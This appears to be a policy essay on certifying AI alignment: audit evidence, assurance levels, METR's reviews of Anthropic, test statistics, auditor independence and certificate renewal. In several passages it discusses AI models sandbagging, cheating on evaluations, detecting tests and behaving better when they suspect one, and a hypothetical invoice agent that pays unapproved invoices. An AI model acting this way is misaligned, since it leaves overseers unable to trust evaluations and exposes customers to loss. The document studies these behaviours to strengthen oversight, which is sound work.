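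So a scheme needs some minimum values of its own. It could take most of them from existing law, where legislatures and courts have already made the difficult choices. The EU chapter partly does this by citing disregard for fundamental rights as an example of misalignment with human values. But countries recognise different rights, so a worldwide scheme will have fewer shared values to draw on. It might require that a certified model not lie to users about being an AI, not deceive its developer about its actions, and not resist correction or shutdown. These requirements are still value judgements. The rule against resisting correction, for instance, gives the developer a lot of power, which is harder to defend if the developer has bad intentions.

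A certifier therefore can't be completely neutral, but it can keep its own requirements few and publish them. It should also name the statement it used, with its date and a link, rather than certify a model as "aligned". The lender's chatbot might still qualify in a country where its sales methods are legal, but borrowers who followed the link would at least find out what the lender built it to do.

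## Testing whether alignment claims hold

Suppose the developer of the invoice-paying agent promises that the agent never pays an invoice without a manager's approval, and says it tested this before release. An auditor can check both claims by reviewing the developer's documents, logs and training records, interviewing its staff, and examining the model itself.

### What an auditor can examine

Documents are easy to get and easy to tidy up. A test report might list 3,000 tasks with no unauthorised payments and leave out an earlier round that went badly. Interviews can reveal the omission, for example if an engineer mentions that the first round produced four unauthorised payments and that the team then rewrote the tasks. Logs are harder to tidy up afterwards because software writes them as the work happens, and they can show which version of the agent took the test. Training records can show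 whether the agent had already practised on the test tasks.

The auditor can also run its own tests, with varying access to the model. With black-box access, it sends prompts and reads the answers, much as a customer would. White-box access lets it inspect everything inside the model, and gray-box access is in between. It also helps if the auditor can switch off the safeguards. If the agent then starts paying unapproved invoices, the customer's protection depends on a filter rather than the model's own behaviour.

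Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can be useful evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, used an AI to review it when testing OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped to establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. But evidence from models' reasoning may be getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are declining, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had expected.

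A correct finding can mislead if it covers only part of what matters, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor might test a company's best-behaved product and miss an internal tool with broader permissions, or test each part of a system separately when the danger lies in the combination. For instance, an invoice agent may pay only approved invoices, while a second agent marks invoices as approved whenever an email says that the manager agreed. Each agent passes its own test, but together they would pay a fraudster who sends such an email.

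### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs below are their estimates, which they consider very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What it could report | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, the model's written reasoning, a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
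| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access, samples of training and test logs, decision records, interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | White-box access, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion between several parties |
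| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent audit teams | The company complies with agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Kinds of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The important step for a certifier is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads the records of release decisions, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. In the invoice agent case, an AAL-2 auditor could discover the round of tests that the report left out. It still assumes that its samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

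In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026.

METR's September 2026 review of Claude Mythos 5.1 is an example of a short engagement. Before Anthropic released the model, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to it, including its reasoning. METR ran a few tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The assessment, which METR described as preliminary, covered the model's ability to do AI research, so even a favourable result would have provided little evidence about alignment.

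The upper levels need tools that do not yet work at scale. At AAL-3, an auditor would have to account for the company's use of computing power, since a secret training run would show up as unexplained use. Brundage and colleagues consider this technically challenging. Auditors also need secure environments where they can examine a model without being able to leak it, and where the developer cannot watch the tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried one such system, but only on small models not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues thought that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

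Better access mostly protects the auditor against a careless or dishonest company. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain even at AAL-3. An auditor who read every log and interviewed every engineer could still certify a model with a flaw that nobody knows how to look for.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best recent example of a deep outside review is METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It didn't examine whether Claude behaves as intended, but an alignment auditor would similarly have to compare a company's public claims with evidence that only the company holds.

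At Anthropic's invitation, METR conducted a review from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The review therefore does not fully match any assurance level. Its length and its use of internal records resemble AAL-2, but the auditors did not test the unreleased models, which mattered most.

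In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised the team. An index combining many benchmarks gave a speedup of 1.9 times, but this ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on one assumption about task difficulty.

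*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the speed-up. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for most of it. Anthropic's staff were more enthusiastic, saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence, which is a sensible way to use interviews and polls in any audit.

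METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

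METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold and that the public report understated the acceleration.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the disagreement was largely about wording and who decides when a threshold has been met. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that Anthropic's threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already met the threshold. In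 an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

A scheme that holds developers to their own thresholds should specify in advance which measure to use, over what period, and whose estimate is final. It should also let auditors report that a claim lacks support without having to prove it false. For example, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

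### What redaction hid

The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact anything that was not already public. It allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR's findings did depend on that material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster.

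| Finding | What an outside reader can check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | The benchmark trend, but not most of the other evidence |
| AI accounts for most of the speed-up | Very little, because Anthropic redacted METR's main reasons |
| No bottleneck is about to slow progress | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the analysis |
| The August report understated the acceleration | The public report and a few quoted passages from the private one |

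METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to a committee of the British House of Commons on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and that the redactions made them hard for others to verify. She declined to provide the unredacted report. The same day, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

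Byrne's request points to a reasonable compromise, since a company can have good reason to hide something from its rivals without having good reason to hide it from everyone. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would send unredacted reports to an oversight body that could inspect the audit itself. They also propose a separate overseer for the auditors. Heavy redaction is also avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

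None of these reviews is a certificate. METR did not apply a scheme's criteria or issue a pass, no separate body reviewed its findings before a decision, and there is no certificate to withdraw if Anthropic changes its practices. But a certifier could have the same right as METR to disclose redactions. If a company has removed evidence that mattered to the result, the certifier should note the removal on the certificate.

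### What a clean test result shows

A certifier can be tempted to treat a test without failures as proof that failures do not happen. Suppose the invoice agent makes an unauthorised payment once in 10,000 runs, and the auditor gives it 3,000 test tasks. The probability that every task goes well is

(1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

If a system makes an unauthorised payment on 0.01% of invoices, an auditor who runs 3,000 tests will see no failures about 74% of the time. A customer that pays 200,000 invoices a month would still have about 20 unauthorised payments a month. The auditor would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If all 3,000 tests are clean, the 3/*n* bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, ten times the true rate.

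The arithmetic also holds only if the auditor sees every result. Suppose the agent is worse and fails once in 1,000 runs. A set of 3,000 tests then has only a 5% chance of showing no failures. But if the developer runs 14 such sets and shows the auditor only the best one, the chance that at least one set has no failures rises to about 51%. A certifier therefore needs the log of every test run, which AAL-1 access may not include.

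Running more tests does not help if none of them includes the condition that makes the agent fail. For example, the agent might fail only when the manager who should approve an invoice has left the company. It could then pass a million tests in which the manager is still employed. The auditor can reduce this problem by drawing tasks at random from customers' past invoices, with their permission. Even then, a clean result applies only to conditions like those in the test. Next year's invoices may differ from last year's, and a fraudster will look for a situation that nobody tested.

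### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the auditor could test it on exact copies of the customer's invoices and still get an unrepresentative result.

OpenAI says its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The latest published rate is in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

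A model can suspect that it is being tested and still do exactly what it would have done anyway, so that figure does not mean the model behaved better in 96% of cases than it would have otherwise. Comparing its behaviour with and without voiced suspicion would help test this, but at a rate of 96%, only 120 out of 3,000 tests would be free of voiced suspicion. If all 120 went well, the 3/*n* bound for such cases would be 2.5%, which is 25 times as high as the bound for the full set. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down, so even those 120 results might not be typical of ordinary use.

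In the worst case, the invoice agent would behave perfectly whenever it identified a task as a likely test, and make an unauthorised payment once in 10,000 runs otherwise. If it identified 96% of the auditor's 3,000 tasks as likely tests, the auditor would miss the problem about 99% of the time, compared with 74% if it identified none. Nobody has shown that any commercial agent behaves this way, but a certifier that looked only at the number of failures could not distinguish such an agent from a reliable one.

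Bad test results are usually more informative than good ones. If an agent makes unauthorised payments even when it suspects it is being checked, a customer has good reason to worry about what it does at other times. The inference could be wrong, since a model might take more liberties if it believes the money is not real. Still, a scheme can reasonably refuse a certificate because of behavioural tests, even if it would not grant one on those tests alone.

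The auditor should report how often the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested alongside how often it failed. The scheme should not reward a low rate of voiced suspicion by itself, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. It should also require evidence from outside the tests, such as logs of the agent's work for real customers. A customer's accounts showing 40 unauthorised payments in a month would be much better evidence than a clean test. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use as well as testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

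### Two ways to word the certificate

Suppose an auditor has spent four months on the invoice agent and found no unauthorised payments in 3,000 tasks. A developer's marketing department might want the certificate to read like this:

> This agent is certified as aligned. Independent experts have verified that it does not make unauthorised payments and that businesses can rely on it without human approval.

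The evidence does not support these claims. "Aligned" has no agreed measure. The tests can establish only that the agent made no unauthorised payments during testing, not that it never makes them. The claim about human approval depends on how much money each customer could lose, which the auditor did not study. The text also has no date or version number, so a reader could apply it to an agent that the developer has since rebuilt.

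A version that the evidence supports is longer and less attractive:

> Between March and June 2026, the auditor gave version 4.2 of the agent 3,000 tasks, drawn at random from three customers' past invoices. The agent made no unauthorised payments. With 95% confidence, its failure rate on tasks of this kind, under test conditions, is below 0.1%. In 1,230 tasks, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, so it may behave worse in ordinary use. The developer's logs show that it completed the tests its own policy required before releasing this version. The auditor relied on the developer's statement that it had supplied all its test results. The auditor did not examine later versions, or this version's work alongside other agents. The developer did not redact any evidence important to these findings.

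Each sentence reports something the auditor did, found or took on trust, and a second auditor could check it against the records. The finding about the logs is the firmest because it concerns the developer's past actions rather than the agent's future behavior. The 0.1% figure is the one customers are most likely to quote without its conditions, so the auditor might prefer to report the raw count instead.

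Few customers will read two paragraphs, so the scheme owner should also write a short version and forbid the developer from using any other. It could be "Version 4.2 tested June 2026; see findings and limits", which would fit on a web page. A hurried reader is less likely to misunderstand this than a badge with a tick, although some developers will not pay for certification if they can only advertise it this plainly.

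### Whether it is too early to certify

Sceptics think that the methods are too immature for any alignment certificate, and the people who develop these methods concede much of the argument. Brundage and colleagues admit that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, and they worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. Taylor and colleagues at AISI write that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. A certifier has less time and less access than the developer, so it cannot guarantee this either.

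A weak certificate might also be worse than none. A finance director who would otherwise have a manager approve every payment an AI system makes might drop that check because the system is certified, and end up with more losses than before, even if everything on the certificate was true. Early certificates could also entrench today's tests, because developers that have passed them would have a reason to resist harder ones.

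Brundage and colleagues reply that even limited outside work provides meaningful evidence compared with a company's assessment of itself. METR's review of the August risk report supports them. The review was incomplete and Anthropic redacted a lot of the evidence, but METR had read both versions of the report, so the public learned how close Anthropic's private estimate was to two. Readers could not have known this from the public version.

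This is a good argument for outside review, but METR did it without issuing a certificate. Certification adds a decision that customers can act on without reading the report, but those who skip the report can easily misread the decision. The sceptics are right about any certificate that calls a model safe or aligned. Their argument is much weaker against one that covers the developer's practices, which auditors already know how to check, and attaches dated test findings. The finance director would learn from such a certificate that the developer tests its agent properly, and she would still have good reason to require a manager's approval for large payments.

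## Choosing and paying the auditors

Suppose an auditor finds that the invoice agent made four unauthorised payments in testing. In most markets, the company that built the agent chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next year. An auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to play down the payments, even if nobody asks for that.

Auditors face pressure before the audit starts, because a developer can describe the audit it has in mind to three firms and hire the one that proposes the fewest tests. Later, the auditor may have to decide whether a failure is major or minor. A minor failure need not delay an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so this decision can determine whether the client is certified on time.

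*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

### What it costs to be strict

Suppose a client is worth $1 million a year to an auditor and would normally stay for four years. If a strict report creates a 50% chance that the client leaves, the auditor's expected loss from being strict is

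0.5 × $1 million × 4 = $2 million

A lenient auditor avoids this loss but risks a penalty. If the chance of detection is *d* and the penalty is *F*, leniency is unprofitable when *d* × *F* is more than $2 million. The penalty must therefore exceed $40 million if the chance of detection is 5%, or $8 million if it is 25%.

Few specialist AI auditors could pay $40 million, and a firm that goes bankrupt pays only what it has. The threat of losing accreditation might deter an auditor more. An auditor with five such clients would lose $20 million of business over four years, but even that would deter leniency only if the chance of detection were above 10%.

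The other option is to reduce what auditors expect to lose by being strict. If a long contract cut the chance of dismissal from 50% to 10%, the expected loss would fall to $400,000, and with a 5% chance of detection, a penalty above $8 million would be enough. Raising the chance of detection from 5% to 25% would lower the required penalty by the same amount. The model leaves out professional pride, which keeps many auditors honest, but a scheme should not depend on it.

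### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested audits in which the client neither chose nor paid the auditor. The study took place in Gujarat, a state in western India, where the High Court introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996 for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant in the study normally hired a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

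The Board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, although the system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed suitable degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the Board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and plants reported paying about 24,000 ($480) on average, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

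The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants in the usual system and changed four things for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
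3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors by accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants in the usual system. They found about 44% of readings over the legal limit, but the auditors had reported only about 16%. The false reports also clustered where they would attract little attention. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. The re-checks found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

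The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. They reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the plants' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the usual system (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

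The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Because the researchers changed everything together, they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when payment for accuracy began, which suggests this part helped. They also think the parts depend on each other. If a plant can still choose its auditor, it can shop for a lenient one even when someone else pays, and auditors who face no re-checks can keep the higher fee regardless of accuracy. A tentative estimate puts the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

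### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's safeguards on paper were auditor qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing certification, but they did not prevent false reports when plants still chose and paid the auditors. This should worry anyone designing an AI scheme, because these safeguards are standard in certification everywhere. A well-known accounting firm has more reputation to lose than a small audit firm in Surat, and Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with a few large auditors. But they add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight.

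Certification schemes could easily copy central payment. Re-checks would be harder to copy because they require something a second auditor can measure again. Much of a data audit can be measured this way. If the first auditor traced 3,000 documents to their licences, a second could trace 600 of them again and count the disagreements. In an alignment audit, the second auditor could repeat some of the logged tests or read the same minutes of a release decision. But two honest experts may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and paying one for agreeing with the other would reward conformity. Payment for accuracy should therefore apply only to the factual parts of an audit.

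The small number of AI developers is another problem. In the first year in Gujarat, 42 audit firms were available for hundreds of similar plants. An AI scheme might cover six to ten developers, so re-checking one audit in five would mean re-checking only one or two a year. Re-checking part of every audit would be better.

Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors to draw from. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, describes a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the supply. Suppose only four firms can examine a frontier model. If two of them have advised the developer and a third is working for its main rival, only one is eligible. The assignment would then not be random, and the developer would know in advance which firm would audit it.

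With so few auditors and developers, the same firms will also deal with each other repeatedly. A firm that is strict with Google this year may want to sell Google security advice next year, so its pay is not fully independent of its report. The scheme would need to ban auditors from selling other services to developers they have recently audited. Yearly rotation would probably do more harm than good, because an auditor needs months to learn how a frontier developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where the cost of getting to know a client is high. A single four-year term that the developer can neither end early nor renew would fit this advice and remove the threat of dismissal.

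The pollution results also suggest that honest reports change behaviour mainly when bad findings have serious consequences. The plants that cleaned up were the ones the Board was likely to shut down. A developer that loses no customers and pays only a small fine after a bad audit may carry on as before, although the public would know more.

### Who could pay

| Payer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
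|---|---|---|
| The developer | Needs no new law or institution | The developer can replace a strict auditor |
| All developers, through a pooled fund or levy | No single developer controls an auditor's fee | If payment is voluntary, a developer can leave |
| Government | The auditor has no client to keep happy | Budgets and political priorities change |
| An insurer | The insurer loses money if the auditor misses an insured risk | It has little reason to look for uninsured harm |
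| Philanthropy | Can start before any law passes | Sums are small, and donors have views and interests of their own |

The developer pays the auditor in most current arrangements, including the audits that Illinois will require. One alternative is for developers to pay into a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends that an independent organisation run the fund, as the Meridian Institute initially did with the AI Safety Fund, partly because competitors that pool money can face antitrust problems. The plan would also set entry requirements for assessors, such as good internal security and a record of attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses.

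A compulsory levy would be stronger than a voluntary fund. A levy of 0.2% of revenue would take $1 million from a developer with $500 million in sales, which is about the minimum cost that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-2 audit. Larger companies would pay far more than their own audits cost, and the surplus could fund re-checks and train new auditors.

Governments already pay for some testing through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Public employees don't depend on a developer for their next contract, but developers can influence the politicians who set an agency's budget. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump.

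Insurers could create demand for audits without any law by refusing to cover unaudited developers. The Decoder describes this as one way to push developers towards outside oversight, along with pressure from business customers. But an insurer that is unsure about a risk can instead exclude it from the policy, and then it no longer has a financial reason to pay anyone to examine it.

Philanthropy has been important in the field's early years. The Decoder reports that AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits, raised $7.5 million. Some of this came from employees of AI companies, who, he says, "know where the bodies are buried". They may also own shares in those companies. $7.5 million would pay for only about seven AAL-2 audits, so donations are better suited to developing methods than to auditing the whole industry every year.

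Of these, a compulsory levy seems the best basis for a permanent scheme, as long as the developer does not choose the auditor. An auditor chosen by the developer still has to please the developer to get the next assignment, even if the fee comes from the levy.

### A clearinghouse for audits

The most developed American proposal for taking the choice of auditor away from developers is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (28 September 2026). It objects that AI safety claims rest on tests by the developers or by vendors they select. The proposed federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to developers. Developers that opted in would pay fees, which would also help new audit firms enter the market. The government would oversee the audit firms directly.

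This would apply the first two parts of the Gujarat reform, assignment and central payment, to AI. Help for new firms would also address the shortage of auditors, which would otherwise leave too few to assign.

The opt-in fee is the weak point because a developer can stay out if it expects a bad report, or leave after receiving one. If six developers each paid $2 million a year and one threatened to leave, the clearinghouse would risk losing a sixth of its income. Its managers would then face a weaker version of the temptation an auditor faces with an unhappy client. Congress could fix this by making the fee compulsory, or large customers could refuse to buy from developers that stay out.

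Political control is a harder problem. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that private auditors under federal oversight could do some of the work. But a federal clearinghouse could come under the same political influence. An administration could protect a favoured company, or punish one it disliked, by choosing its auditor. Assigning auditors by public lottery among qualified firms would make this more difficult, but whoever decides which firms qualify would still have a lot of power.

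Developers would also have to show their most valuable secrets to a firm they had not chosen. They could reasonably ask for the right to object once to an assigned auditor, on documented grounds such as poor security or work for a rival. Unlimited objections would let them choose the auditor again.

Assigning auditors neutrally would not fix an audit that examines the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that badly designed assessment in general could protect AI companies more than people. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

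### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after the clearinghouse proposal, President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which lets the companies choose their auditors. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Brockman signed for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, and the chief executives for the other four.

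Each company agreed to four layers of checks. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, and set up an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure that staff fix problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will also assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended (quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). The auditor therefore starts from the developer's own controls, as in Illinois.

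The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that it was wise to put so much faith in self-policing, and Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center called for legal liability and regulation instead.

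The promises had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met a government task force. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), they now have until 31 December to hire an external auditor and form the internal team, but there is no penalty for missing the deadline. The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). This order seems wrong, since a company that hires its auditor before the standards exist can choose a firm and a scope that suit it.

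Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, complained in November that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, for example if one hired the firm that helped design its controls and the other gave full access to a firm with no ties to it. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the auditors' work.

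Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so a rule that favoured accredited firms would bring it business. Her complaint is still correct, as anyone can confirm from the accord's two pages. The commercial interest shows more in what her remedies leave out, since developers would still choose and pay firms like hers. Most of the remedies resemble safeguards that Gujarat already had. Independent review is the exception, if the reviewers repeat some of the work instead of only reading the file. California's new law on auditors has its own independence rules, but the accord does not adopt them.

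### Evaluators' ties and beliefs

Some people also question whether the existing specialists are independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider them too close to the leading developers. Critics have also criticized evaluators, including people at METR, for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of its members regard catastrophic risk from AI as one of the world's most urgent problems.

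The critics point to METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR. METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials add that AI research has always been a small field, and that people who have built frontier models are well placed to test them.

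The critics' two complaints concern opposite biases. An evaluator whose spouse sits on the board, or who used to work for the company, might be too lenient. If the same evaluator believes AI could be catastrophic, they might be too harsh, or focus too much on rare disasters and too little on everyday failures, such as a pharmacy chatbot giving wrong doses.

Personal ties are the easier of the two to deal with. METR's answer about the timing is relevant but incomplete, because someone can be discussing a board seat before taking it, and readers cannot check. A scheme could require evaluators to declare their own and their partners' jobs, shares and current job negotiations, and keep them off audits where these create a conflict of interest. The restriction should apply client by client, so that it does not empty an already small pool of evaluators. A former Anthropic engineer, for example,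 could stay off audits of Anthropic for two years and still audit Google.

Beliefs can't be grounds for exclusion in the same way. Almost anyone who knows enough to audit a frontier model has an opinion about how dangerous it is, and someone who thinks the risks are exaggerated is biased too. METR does not seem simply alarmist, since it agreed in its review of Anthropic's August report that catastrophic risk was low. It would be better to put people with different views on each audit team, settle on the tests before anyone sees the results, and let members publish a dissent. That would cost more than sending one firm, which is another reason to pay for audits from a levy.

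## Renewing and withdrawing certificates, and giving developers a reason to seek them

Suppose the invoice agent passes its audit in June 2026 and the developer receives a certificate for version 4.2. In September the developer moves its customers to version 5, which runs on a new model and can also change suppliers' bank details. The certificate is still accurate for version 4.2, but nobody uses that version any more.

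### How long a certificate should last

The three-year ISO/IEC 42001 cycle, with its yearly checks, suits a company's routines better than its products. If an agent changes every three months, customers will be using an unexamined version for nine months of the year.

Checking after every change closes this gap, but it takes time. If each check takes four weeks and the developer releases four updates a year, it must either delay each release by four weeks or sell an uncertified agent for 16 weeks of the year. The developer also has a reason to describe a big change as a small one. With continuous checking, the certifier reads the agent's logs while the agent works and could notice a new problem within days, but only if it appears in the logs. The quarterly retests under AIUC-1 are a compromise.

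A scheme can combine these approaches by keeping the three-year cycle for the management system and ending the agent's certificate when the developer replaces the named version, unless the certifier has already tested the new one. The first version of California's SB 813 would have made certifiers settle such questions in advance. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), each certifier's plan had to specify how long a certificate lasted and which technical thresholds would require a new one. The final law has no such requirement. For the invoice agent, the triggers might look like this:

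| Change | What the certifier checks again | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New underlying model | All the behavioural tests | Before release |
| New tools or wider permissions | What the agent does with its new powers, alone and alongside other agents | Before release |
| New training data | Licences for the new sources, and a sample of the documents | Before release of a model trained on them |
| Small update or new instructions | A short set of tests that the certifier chooses | Within a week |
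| New owner or business model | Who can stop a release, and which policies have changed | Within three months |
| Serious incident | The cause, and whether the developer's monitoring caught it | Immediately |

Changes that others can verify should trigger retesting, whether or not the developer considers them significant. A hash of the model file changes whenever the model does, and anyone can compare this month's list of tools with last month's. Neither check shows how much the agent's behaviour has changed, so the certifier should be free to follow a short test with a longer one.

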